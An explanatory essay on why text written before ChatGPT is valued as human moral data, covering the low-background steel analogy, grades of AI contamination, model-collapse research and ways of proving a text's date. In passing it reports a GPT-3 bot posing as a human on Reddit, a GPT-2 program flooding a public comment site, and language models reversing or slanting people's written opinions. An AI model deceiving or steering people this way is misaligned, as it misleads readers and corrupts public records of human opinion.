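# Text written before chatbots as a source of human moral data

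## Why text from before chatbots is compared to low-background steel

Pre-chatbot text is text that provably existed before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, people had written nearly everything that other people read. Since then, AI systems have written or edited a large share of new articles, posts and comments, and readers often cannot tell which. Anyone who wants to know what people think, in their own words, therefore has reason to value the older text, whose supply is fixed, including those who want AI systems to learn right and wrong from human writing.

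Programmers and journalists often compare text written before chatbots to low-background steel, the metal that physicists took from old warships because newer steel carried traces of nuclear fallout. The comparison makes it easy to see why the date of a text should matter so much, but it is misleading in a few ways that are important for moral writing.

### Language models, training text and moral data

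A language model is a computer program that calculates, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. To write, it picks a probable word, adds it to the text and calculates again. The probabilities come from training, in which a computer goes through an enormous body of writing, the training text, and slightly adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers whenever its prediction misses the word that actually came next. The resulting program mimics the patterns and styles of human writing, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). For chatbots such as ChatGPT, the company then adjusts the numbers again, using example answers that people have written or people's ratings of the chatbot's answers.

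A model's moral answers come from the same process. In an invented example, a woman writes on a forum that her father left her his house and left nothing to her brother, who nursed him for six years. She asks whether it would be wrong to sell the house and keep the money. A stranger replies that it would, because her brother gave up his job to provide that care and their father was too ill by the end to change the will. If the training text contains many threads like this one, and most replies side with the carer, a model will tend to do the same and give similar reasons. The later round of ratings can change the answer, but those ratings also record what some group of people thought was right.

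The stranger's reply is moral data, meaning a recorded human judgment of right or wrong, with reasons, that can be used to train, test or correct an AI system. To test a model, a researcher gives it the woman's question without the reply and compares its verdict with the stranger's. The reasons matter because a bare "yes, you'd be wrong" doesn't show whether the brother's lost job or the father's illness decided the matter, and the next case may have only one of the two.

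### The loop

Suppose the stranger pastes the woman's post into a chatbot, likes the answer, changes a few words and posts it as her own reply. A company that gathers forum threads a year later will collect it as a human judgment and train a new model on it. People will use that model to write more replies, and companies will train later models on those. AI-written, AI-edited or AI-suggested content in text that readers take to be human is usually called AI contamination.

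Model output can also enter the loop through the ratings, because a company that pays for human judgments directly can end up buying a model's judgments too. In June 2023, the technology blogger Matt Rickard pointed out in *The Low-Background Steel of AI* that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks such as labelling data, were already using language models to do the work.

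The most publicized harm is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output grow steadily worse. In the basic experiment, which Scientific American described in 2023, researchers train a model on human text, have it generate more text, train a fresh copy on that text, and repeat. People disagree about how much this threatens real systems. Rickard himself allowed that machine text might be better training material than human text, with its mistakes and biases, and asked whether spell-checkers had ever harmed models. John Graham-Cumming, a programmer who features heavily in the history of the steel comparison, recalled on Hacker News that a spam filter he wrote in the early 2000s worked well when it retrained on its own verdicts, provided it used only those made with fairly high confidence. In May 2026, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data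 Cannibalism'* (2026) reported that a single data point from the outside world might be enough to prevent collapse.

Even if they are right and collapse never comes, the problem for moral data remains, because it has little to do with whether models write gibberish. A company that tests its model against forum replies contaminated with AI text is partly comparing it with an earlier model. A high score then shows that the two models agree, but not what people would have said. Chatbots can also influence the replies of people who never paste their output. One participant in the frontpage thread worried about humans training on AI output, and gave the example of a rare fish whose search results now include a widely shared fake image. Someone who has asked a chatbot about a few family quarrels may well adopt its way of weighing them in a reply she types herself.

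Scientific American explained that old steel is wanted because a Geiger counter is useless if it detects its own radiation. That reason fits this worry better than it fits model collapse.

### What happened to steel

Steelmakers turn iron into steel by blowing air, or oxygen extracted from air, through the molten metal. That air held no radioactive fallout until 16 July 1945, when the United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. Over the next two decades, the nuclear powers exploded many more bombs in the atmosphere. Radioactive particles spread around the world, and steelworks drew them in with the air, leaving traces in the steel that were far too small to matter in a bridge or a car.

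Radioactive traces in steel mattered in instruments that measure very weak radiation, because a detector registers a particle from its own casing in the same way as a particle from the thing under study. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* reports that some of the events physicists look for at SNOLAB, a laboratory two kilometres underground in Canada, may happen about once a year in each tonne of detector material. At that rate, a few radioactive decays in the wall of the apparatus would hide the signal.

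So laboratories looked for steel made before the bomb. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built a shielded room from the hull of the scrapped battleship USS Indiana, with plating about 30 centimetres thick. Another source was Scapa Flow, off the north of Scotland, where the German navy sank about fifty of its own ships after the First World War to keep them from the British. Futurism quotes Maurice Chiodo of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, who called the German admiral's decision the "greatest contribution to nuclear medicine in the world."

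Swan, in *Epochs of contamination*, a column for a laboratory trade magazine, suspects that low-background steel was never very rare, since one battleship contains enough for a great many Geiger counters, and that its price mostly reflected the difficulty of salvaging it. Electronic Design treats the physicist hunting for shipwrecks as something of a legend. Press stories keep citing demand for this steel as the reason salvors strip war graves in Asian waters, so Jones, Berry and Richardson examined that explanation in *Is pre-nuclear steel behind WWII ship targeting?*, though ordinary scrap may well be the real attraction.

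Low-background steel is mostly no longer needed, because ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most instruments. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the fallout decayed. Cobalt-60, one of the troublesome substances, has a half-life of a little over five years. At its peak, fallout from testing added 0.11 millisieverts a year to the average person's radiation dose, but by 2008 it added only 0.005. Natural sources add about 2.4.

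Manufacturers learned to make metal with very little radioactivity for the most sensitive experiments. The builders of PandaX-II, a dark matter detector in China, ordered a special batch of stainless steel whose cobalt-60 measured about one millibecquerel per kilogram or less. One millibecquerel is about one radioactive decay every seventeen minutes.

### From a tweet to a catalogue

The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald seems to have been among the first to apply this comparison to text. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, McDonald wrote on Twitter that future AI might need training data from before 2022, much as particle detectors need steel from before the atomic bomb. ChatGPT answers that looked right but were often wrong had already flooded the moderators of Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers. Users of the community site MetaFilter discussed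 the problem that same day in *Stack Overflow temporarily bans AI-generated answers* (2022). Before Christmas, someone on Hacker News asked whether AI had ended the internet's "low background radiation" era. In *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, Pant (2025) thinks that several people had the idea independently, which the dates make plausible.

In March 2023 Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, set up a website called lowbackgroundsteel.ai, but few people noticed it. Rickard set out the argument in a one-page post that June. The press gave the subject little coverage until June 2025, after Graham-Cumming had described the site on his blog. The Register (2025) likened ChatGPT's release to the Trinity test, and three days later *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we're hoarding pre-AI content* (Edwards, 2025) introduced the site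 to readers of the technology magazine Ars Technica.

Graham-Cumming made a catalogue of collections that others keep. It lists a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, the Library of Congress's photographs, and the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of open-source software from February 2020 that GitHub stored in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. It also lists wordfreq, a database of how often people use each word, whose maintainer stopped updating it because machine-generated text had spoiled the counts. Graham-Cumming does not oppose AI, and in the frontpage thread he said his purpose was to keep track of things "that we know humans made."

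Little of this is moral data. Wikipedia requires its editors to leave out their own judgments, and computer code and photographs don't contain any. Gutenberg's sermons, essays and novels do contain moral judgments with reasons, mostly from people who died long ago, but none of these sources includes the reply about the brother and the house.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, holds far more. Its Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, passed a trillion pages in October 2025. Swan calls the Archive the digital equivalent of low-background steel. That description fits the copies made before December 2022, but the Archive has never stopped collecting, and it now sets out to record the AI era as well. As Gold reported for CNN in *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved*, its staff write hundreds of questions a day based on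 the news, put them to chatbots and keep the answers. A project called Ask Me Twice, listed on the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* page, does this on a regular schedule with many chatbots around the world. Mark Graham (2026), who directs the Wayback Machine, described the project's aim as preserving what the AIs said and when they said it, in *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)*, a session at a summer camp for web developers.

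A collector of pre-chatbot text would want to keep out a record of chatbot answers, but such a record could still help in judging later writing. If somebody had saved the popular chatbots' answers in a given month to a question like the one about the house, a researcher could at least see how closely the forum's replies from that month resembled them.

### Testing the comparison

The comparison holds up best on the date. Chiodo told The Register, in remarks that Futurism repeats, that everything before 2022 is "safe, fine, clean" and everything after it is dirty. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article on the website of a Harvard law journal, concludes that companies that gathered their text early own a nearly clean supply, and that the later newcomers start, the worse their supply will be. The cutoff is slightly blurred because language models existed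 before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center ran an AI detector over old copies of web pages, and it flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages in both 2021 and 2022, which may be early machine texts or the detector's mistakes. The cutoff for steel is blurred too, because fallout took years to build up after July 1945.

Contamination is easier to measure in steel than in text. A laboratory can put a piece of any steel next to a detector and count the decays. Electronic Design notes that physicists like old steel because its radioactive history is simpler to understand, but careful teams test it anyway, so they don't have to rely on its age. With text, the date is often the only evidence. AI detectors do show trends across large collections, but Pew Research Center concedes that they sometimes misjudge single documents in both directions, and a three-sentence forum reply gives them very little text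 to analyze. There may not even be a definite quantity to measure, since, as Pant observes, radioactive atoms are either in the metal or not, whereas AI can influence a piece of writing to any degree. Dates can also be wrong, and the Harvard article warns that anyone can alter a date stamp. A participant in the frontpage thread wished that people had started around 2015 to put cryptographic time stamps, which nobody can change undetected, on all existing data.

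Fallout faded because governments stopped producing it and what remained decayed. Machine-written text does not decay, and it is still being produced, with no treaty in prospect to end it. Production may have levelled off, since according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the share of new online articles that are mainly AI-generated has hovered around half since early 2025. But even if that share holds steady, the machine-written share of all online text will keep rising as older pages become a smaller part of the total.

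Manufacturers can also make clean steel to order, which makes the comparison more hopeful than Pant allows. He says nobody can make steel without exposing it to today's air, whereas people still write without AI. He is right about writing, but the PandaX-II batch shows that he is wrong about steel. Writing is similar to steel in this respect, because people can still write down their moral views without a chatbot. The difficulty is showing afterwards that they did, whereas the PandaX-II team could measure the radioactivity of its batch when it arrived.

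Text from before chatbots also differs from low-background steel in that using it doesn't reduce the supply. A laboratory that builds a room from a battleship's steel leaves less for others, but any number of people can copy the same forum archive if its owners let them.

The largest difference between the steel and the text is how they are used. In a detector, the steel is usually the shield or the frame. It only has to add nothing to the reading, and plates from 1919 do that as well as they ever did. Moral text is itself the data, so its content matters, and that content reflects the years in which people wrote it. A reply from 2015 about the house and the brother is probably almost as useful now. But suppose the woman had instead asked whether she wronged her brother by letting a chatbot write their father's eulogy. A forum thread from before the end of 2022 is unlikely to cover that question.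 People had by then written a great deal about grief, honesty and using other people's words, and some of it is relevant to her case, but somebody living now has to judge how much.

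## Deciding what counts as contamination and how much is tolerable

AI can influence a piece of writing at several points, and some uses of moral data can tolerate more of this influence than others. For example, the stranger who told the woman that selling the house and keeping the money would wrong her brother may have pasted that reply from a chatbot. The stranger may instead have written it and had a chatbot correct it, or asked a chatbot what matters in such disputes and then answered in her own words. Or she may have had no help with the reply but spent the past year discussing her own family with a chatbot.

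These cases can be called AI-written, AI-edited, AI-suggested and AI-shaped text. AI-shaped text contains no AI content, so the usual definition of AI contamination excludes it, but it still matters for some purposes.

### Four grades of AI involvement

AI-written text is the clearest case of contamination, though the person who posted it may agree with every word. If someone pasted a chatbot's reply because it matched her own view, the verdict is still hers, but the reasons came from the chatbot. A collector who only counts verdicts might keep the text, but a collector of moral data can't, because moral data includes the reasons.

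Editing by a language model can change what a writer claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. A model instructed to fix the grammar reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". All three models moved the essays towards favouring the cars, whereas students revising their own drafts made small changes in many directions.

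The same team had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Compared with having no chatbot, heavy use of one raised the proportion of essays that took no side by 68.9 percent. Such essays are a serious fault in moral data because they contain no verdict.

AI-suggested text is harder to classify. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, most of them with a slanted assistant that offered phrases whenever they paused. The median writer with an assistant accepted 28 words in an essay of 112, but the topics it suggested appeared in the essays even after the researchers accounted for the accepted words. In interviews, one writer said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind unprompted, and others who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against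 it. The interviewees mostly felt in full control, so asking writers whether AI influenced them won't establish whether it did.

More reassuringly, Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of unaided writers. The results may differ because these participants chose when to consult the chatbot, whereas Bhat's assistant, which the researchers had told to take a side, interrupted people before they had finished thinking. Even so, people who only consulted the chatbot cited expert opinion in their essays, which unaided writers rarely did.

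There is less evidence about AI-shaped text. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in people's messages to chatbots after new GPT versions came out. It proposes that this happens through a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and strengthen them. The timing fits, but a new version can also attract different users or tasks. The study also looks at messages to chatbots, not at what people write to each other.

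### Which grades matter for which use

Testing a model calls for the strictest standard. Suppose a model agrees with 70 percent of human verdicts and 95 percent of another chatbot's verdicts. If a tenth of the test replies are AI-written, its score rises to 72.5 percent even though the model hasn't improved. AI-edited and AI-suggested replies push the score the same way, so a test set should exclude all three kinds. (Developers usually use "contamination" to mean test questions that a model has already seen in training, as *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* notes.) AI-shaped replies matter only if the test is meant to compare the model with people whom AI has not influenced.

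When the aim is to measure public opinion, a chatbot's influence on what people believe is not an error. If a woman has come to believe, after many conversations with a chatbot, that carers deserve a larger inheritance, a survey should count her opinion as it would if she had got it from any other source. AI editing is a bigger problem here than it looks, because a researcher has to infer the opinion from the words. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help systematically changes the way readers perceive writers and their views.

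In the short run, training tolerates contamination better than any other use. A few AI-written replies among millions hardly change what a model learns about common views, though they can change what it learns about rare ones. Over many rounds of training, human writing shaped by AI also matters, because a model that learns from people who learned from its predecessor gets less and less independent correction. Only text written before chatbots avoids this problem.

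### How much a given share distorts

The basic arithmetic is short. Let c be the share of AI texts in a collection. A moral view appears in a share p of the human texts and a share q of the AI texts. The collection then shows the view at a rate of

(1 − c)p + cq,

which differs from the true rate p by c(q − p). The error depends on how much AI text there is and on how far AI text departs from human text on this particular question. If q equals p, no amount of AI text changes the count.

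Suppose 40 percent of people think the sister should share the house, that view appears in 70 percent of AI texts, and 24 percent of the collection is AI text. The human part contributes 0.76 × 40 = 30.4 percentage points and the AI part 0.24 × 70 = 16.8, so the collection shows 47.2 percent. If the true figure were 45 percent, the collection would show 51 percent, making a minority view look like a majority view.

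Collecting more text doesn't reduce the 7.2-point error from AI text. With 10,000 replies, chance alone would put the 40 percent figure off by about one point either way. Ten million replies would shrink that chance error but leave the error from AI text unchanged, so the wrong figure would look more precise.

If 5 percent of people hold a view that never appears in AI text, the collection shows it at 0.76 × 5 = 3.8 percent. The error is only 1.2 points, much smaller than before, but the view has lost almost a quarter of its share. A tolerance set in percentage points would accept this error.

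A q of zero is plausible. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 human essays from 195 New York Times debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. The models did better when asked for as much variety as possible, together recovering 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that one person had made.

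One of the debates asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the rest, and the same argument appeared in the typical essay from each of the five models. Another writer argued that religious purification is a search for the sacred, an argument that appeared in none of the models' typical essays. If essays like the models' made up 24 percent of a collection, the share of essays making the first argument would rise from 22 percent to about 41 percent, and the share making the second would fall from 11 percent to about 8 percent. Nine writers is a very small sample. The contrast would also be smaller in an ordinary forum thread, because newspaper editors presumably invite people who disagree.

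The formula c(q − p) gives the true error only if people who use AI would otherwise have written like everyone else. If carers are more likely to use a chatbot because they are short of time, their views will also be underrepresented in the human-written part, and the true error will differ from the formula's result. For AI-edited text, q must describe the texts after editing, and p what the same people would have written without AI. Hardly anyone has measured these values for moral questions.

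### Model collapse and the replies to it

The formula covers one collection. Research on model collapse is about what happens when models train on such collections again and again. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, is the standard account. In its version of the basic experiment, a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, and each later model trained on its predecessor's output. With none of the original text kept, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. Mixing a random tenth of the original back in each time kept the damage minor.

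They separate early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original. Collapse happens partly because models can't represent every pattern and training is imperfect, but the main cause is sampling, which would have this effect even on a perfect learner. One unlucky sample may be enough to lose something rare, though common things can survive many. Something with a probability below one in a million will appear, on average, less than once in a million samples. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* gives the example of a population in which 1 percent of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people will contain no red hat about 82 percent of the time. A model that learns only from that sample can't produce red hats, and neither can any model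 that learns only from its output.

The simplest mathematical case is a normal curve. A researcher draws n numbers from it, fits a new curve by maximum likelihood (choosing the curve under which those numbers are most probable), and repeats the process with the new curve. Each fitted curve is centred on the sample's own average, which always lies at least as close to the sampled numbers as the true average does. The fit therefore underestimates the spread, keeping on average a fraction 1 − 1/n of the variance. With 100 samples per round, an average of about 61 percent of the original variance remains after 50 rounds (0.99 to the power of 50).

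The standard correction for this bias keeps the average variance constant, but collapse still happens. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance shrinks to zero in every run. The average stays constant only because a few runs have a very large variance before they too collapse. They also show that a word that occurs m times in the original text survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/k). After ten rounds, this lower bound is nearly 100 percent for a word with 500 occurrences, but only 39 percent for a word with five.

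All of this assumes that each round of training discards the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old pages stay on the internet when new ones arrive. They trained language models on short children's stories, and in each round either replaced the existing stories or added new ones to them. The models got steadily worse when the stories were replaced, but their error stayed flat or fell when new stories were added.

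They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, but if the data accumulates, the additions shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so their sum never exceeds about 1.64. The experiment shows that keeping the first data set prevents runaway error, but it provides little evidence about human writing in particular, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

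Later work has mostly agreed with Gerstgrasser and colleagues on runaway error, with reservations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, which explains much of the disagreement. Two teams had looked at the same graph, where error doubled and then levelled off, and one called it collapse while the other said collapse had been avoided. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated real and synthetic data can still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think accumulation only delays the problem. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warned that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse.

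The most useful result for a collector comes from *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026), which studied a normal curve repeatedly refitted to a growing mix of real and generated samples that can't be told apart. If every new batch contains some fixed share of fresh real data, however small, the estimate eventually converges on the true curve, though more slowly once more than half of each batch is synthetic. With no fresh real data, it never converges on the true curve, although the average shortfall in variance never exceeds twice its initial value. Applied to text, this suggests that an archive of pre-chatbot writing can limit the damage, but that undoing it requires a continuing supply of new human writing.

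### Whether this holds for minority moral views

The encouraging results concern average loss, which is a poor guide to rare views. In the example above, AI text reduced a view's share from 5 percent to 3.8 percent. A model that learned the lower figure would predict people's verdicts less well, but its average loss on that question would rise by less than 1 percent. In real training, the verdict is a handful of words among hundreds, so the change would be even harder to detect.

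Experiments on images show the same thing. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated data for a model that generates faces, it still produced men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose rare content, though they think the popular fear of collapse is overblown, and they say nobody knows how much will be lost or how fast. In *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss will fall hardest on communities with little text online, and that the danger is models becoming narrow rather than producing gibberish.

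A view can also stay as common as before but lose some of its substance. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image model for six rounds on pictures of clothing. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. In moral data, the equivalent would be a forum where as many replies as before side with the brother, but fewer mention the job he gave up. Kim and colleagues found something similar. Among essays making the same main argument, 41 percent of the supporting points in human essays were unique, compared with 9.1 percent in the models' essays, where the points tended to be general and hedged.

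For minority moral views, the mixture formula is probably a better guide than the collapse theorems, and it gives more reason to worry. The theorems describe models that reproduce their training data as faithfully as they can. A view that 5 percent of people hold isn't rare in the theorems' sense. It might appear millions of times in a hundred million forum replies, and by Suresh's formula, chance would take an enormous number of rounds to remove it. But companies adjust chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and Kim and colleagues found that stand-ins for human raters preferred both the common arguments and the AI essays. So q can be far below p from the first round, without many rounds of chance losses.

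### Writing the tolerance down

A collector should set the tolerance before gathering anything, because afterwards it's tempting to choose whatever limit the collection already meets. Zhang and colleagues give a good example of how to do this for repeated training. They specify the content to protect, the share of it that must survive, the number of rounds, and the risk of failure they will accept. In their main experiments, half the original share must remain after six rounds, with at most a 20 percent chance of falling short. Half seems much too lax for a moral view, but because they state their choice openly, anyone can dispute it.

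For a single collection, an illustrative statement might run:

- **Use:** testing a model on disputes about family care.
- **What counts:** AI-written, AI-edited and AI-suggested replies. AI-shaped replies are allowed.
- **Overall verdicts:** the share siding with the carer may be off by at most 2 percentage points.
- **Rare reasons:** any reason that at least 5 percent of human replies give must keep at least 90 percent of its share.

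Each of the last two lines gives a limit on c. For the verdicts, the limit is the permitted error divided by the largest plausible gap between q and p. If the collector thinks that gap could reach 30 points, c can be at most 2/30, or 6.7 percent. For the rare reasons, she should assume the worst case, that AI text never contains them. Their frequency then falls to 1 − c of its original value, and the limit is 10 percent. She uses the smaller of the two limits. If she doesn't know how much AI text differs from human text on her question, the gap could be almost 100 points, and the limit falls to about 2 percent.

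She also has to explain how she will show that the collection meets the limit. No method of recognizing AI involvement is perfect, because detectors make mistakes and an argument suggested by AI may leave no trace once someone puts it in their own words. With a perfect method, finding no AI involvement in 44 randomly chosen replies would be enough to put c below 6.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. If she instead relies on a date filter and cautiously assumes that AI was involved in everything written after the cutoff, such material can make up at most 6.7 percent of the collection.

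## Selecting text by date and proving that the date is right

A date filter keeps a text only if there is evidence that it existed before a chosen day. The collector chooses the day, finds out when each text existed, removes anything added or changed after that day, and searches what remains for later material that got through. Most of the difficulty is in finding reliable evidence, because a web page can still show an old date after someone has changed its text.

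### Choosing the cut-off

Three cut-off dates are worth comparing: June 2020, when OpenAI began offering its language model GPT-3 to outside developers; the start of 2022; and 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A cut-off at ChatGPT's release keeps the most text, but it also admits more than two years of GPT-3's output. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Even at a constant rate, it would have produced about 2.8 trillion words between then and ChatGPT's release. Most of them probably never appeared in public as somebody's opinion, since the applications OpenAI describes include search tools, summaries of customer feedback and characters in interactive stories. A second, commercial detector that Pew Research Center ran on pages from before ChatGPT flagged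 very few of them, so much of the 1 percent that the main detector flagged was probably human writing. On average, then, this cut-off is well within the 6.7 percent limit in the example of family disputes.

Some places had much more machine-written text than average. In autumn 2020, a GPT-3 bot posted about once a minute for more than a week on r/AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users. It answered a question for people who had once been suicidal, the kind of thread a collector of moral data would want. The bot credited its parents and teachers with keeping it alive, and its reply received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt answers. *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (The Next Web, 2020) reported that hundreds of the bot's posts stayed up after it was discovered.

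A cut-off of June 2020 excludes that bot's text, but not text from GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a program that used the smallest version of GPT-2 in October 2019 to comment on a plan to change Idaho's public health insurance. The program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3 percent of all comments about the plan on the government's website, and Weiss then withdrew them. Readers who had practised on more obvious examples classified the program's comments correctly 49.63 percent of the time, no better than chance.

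People also produced fake opinions in bulk without AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). Many came from templates. One sentence that Weiss reconstructs has eight slots with three possible phrases each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. By estimates that Weiss cites, over 99 percent of the probably authentic comments supported net neutrality, but among all the comments about 17 million opposed it and 5 million supported it. Template letters can distort a count of opinions even more than AI text does, and no plausible cut-off date removes them. A collector has to search for near-duplicates or leave such consultations out.

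Machine translation is also older than all three dates, since Google launched its free translator in 2006. A translated post normally keeps its writer's verdict and reasons, but the program may have chosen between the words "shame" and "guilt".

The earlier cut-offs also exclude a lot of argument. A cut-off of June 2020 loses about two and a half years, including nearly the whole dispute over compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. A cut-off at the start of 2022 loses eleven months, including the reaction to the US Supreme Court's ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. ChatGPT's release is the better cut-off for most uses, though a small test set can do without the later text and use June 2020. The main advantage of the start of 2022 is that it leaves a margin for dates that are a few months wrong, but that doesn't help with a page that somebody rewrote in 2024.

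### Evidence of when a text existed

A printed copy is the clearest evidence of a text's date. Many countries have a legal deposit law, which requires publishers to send a copy of each publication to a national library. The library records when the copy arrived, and nobody can quietly change the words afterwards. These records make it easy to date a newspaper's advice column from 2015, but they don't help with a forum reply that never appeared in print.

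For web writing, the best commonly available evidence of date is an archived capture. An archive's crawler, a program that visits web addresses one after another, requests a page and saves the server's response with the time of the visit. The archive records that time, so the page's owner can't alter it. A capture from before the cut-off shows that the text existed by then, which is all the filter has to establish. It doesn't show when the text was written, since a reply saved on 3 May 2021 may have been a day old or ten years old.

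A page's own date field is much weaker evidence. The site's software writes the date into the page's code, and whoever runs the site can change it. The date can also be wrong by mistake, for instance when an editor rewrites an article and leaves the original date in place. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Most pages have no date field, and Pew Research Center found one in only 10 to 15 percent of its samples.

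A cryptographic hash with a trusted timestamp is harder to fake than any of these. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If someone saved the hash in 2019 in a record that nobody can rewrite, anyone who has the file today can recompute the hash and confirm that this exact file existed in 2019.

Todd developed OpenTimestamps, a free timestamping system that uses the Bitcoin blockchain as that record. The blockchain is the digital currency's public ledger, and its past entries are practically impossible to alter. The system combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single string remains, which goes into a Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin Magazine reported that Todd did this with 750 million hashes of files from the Internet Archive. Checking one of these files takes about thirty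 other hashes, one for each round of pairing.

However, those files were books, recordings, documents and software. The exercise did not yet cover the Wayback Machine's web pages, according to Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology*. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) points out that similar services stamp only the files or hashes that users send them, not web pages directly. Nobody can fill this gap now, because stamping a hash today proves only that the file exists today.

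Independent timestamps would have been useful in 2018, when the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with her old blog posts or with the Internet Archive's copies of them. The Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban, Klein and colleagues note in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023) that the Archive's case would have been stronger if an outside service had been checking the copies.

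Researchers tested whether outsiders could hash archived pages, as displayed in a browser, to check that the pages had not changed. They downloaded 16,627 pages 39 times each over 442 days. Of these pages, 88.45 percent gave more than one hash, because archives rewrite links, add banners and rebuild each page from parts. A collector who wants lasting proof should therefore hash the archive's stored file, if the archive provides it.

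For everyday moral writing, a collector should use print where it exists and captures for nearly everything else. A timestamped hash helps but is rarely available, and a date field is only a hint about where to look for a capture.

### Removing later edits and reposts

A capture dates only the text it contains, not the text now at the same address. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) examined just over a million web addresses cited in scientific articles between 1997 and 2012. The team looked for captures of each address from before and after the article came out, and found both for about 64 percent. For about 30 percent of the addresses, the two captures matched closely enough for the team to be fairly sure what the page had contained in between. The content at more than three quarters of those addresses had since changed from what the article cited.

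Search engines' date filters let later text through. El Lahib and colleagues used Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters to look for pages from before a given day, and about a third of the pages returned contained later information. For cut-off days in 2021 and 2022, the share was over 46 percent. One such page was a 2017 missile database that its owners had kept updating. Another was a 2016 article with a December 2023 headline in a box of related stories. A language model judged the pages, and its severity scores matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of a sample. The searches were about questions in the news, where pages change often, so old advice threads should contain less later information. Still, a collector should copy the text from the archived capture and never from the live page.

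Even an archived page can contain text written after its capture date. The archive rebuilds the page from pieces that its crawler may have saved seconds or years apart, using the version of each piece saved closest in time to the main page. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) sorts these pieces by whether they existed in their archived form when the crawler saved the main page, though some can't be classified for lack of information. Many sites load comments as a separate piece, so an article from 2021 may appear with comments from 2024. The safest source is the text in the main file, but menus, boxes of related stories and the archive's own banner still have to be removed.

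Reposts cause the opposite error. If someone copied a letter from 2015 onto a new page in 2024, a filter that checks only the new page will reject the letter. The collector can solve this by comparing texts across the whole collection and keeping only the copy with the earliest capture.

### How builders of historical collections look for leaks

Leakage is text from after the cutoff date that gets into a collection despite the filter. Vintage models are language models trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. People who build them have studied leakage closely, because one late document can give a model knowledge from after that date.

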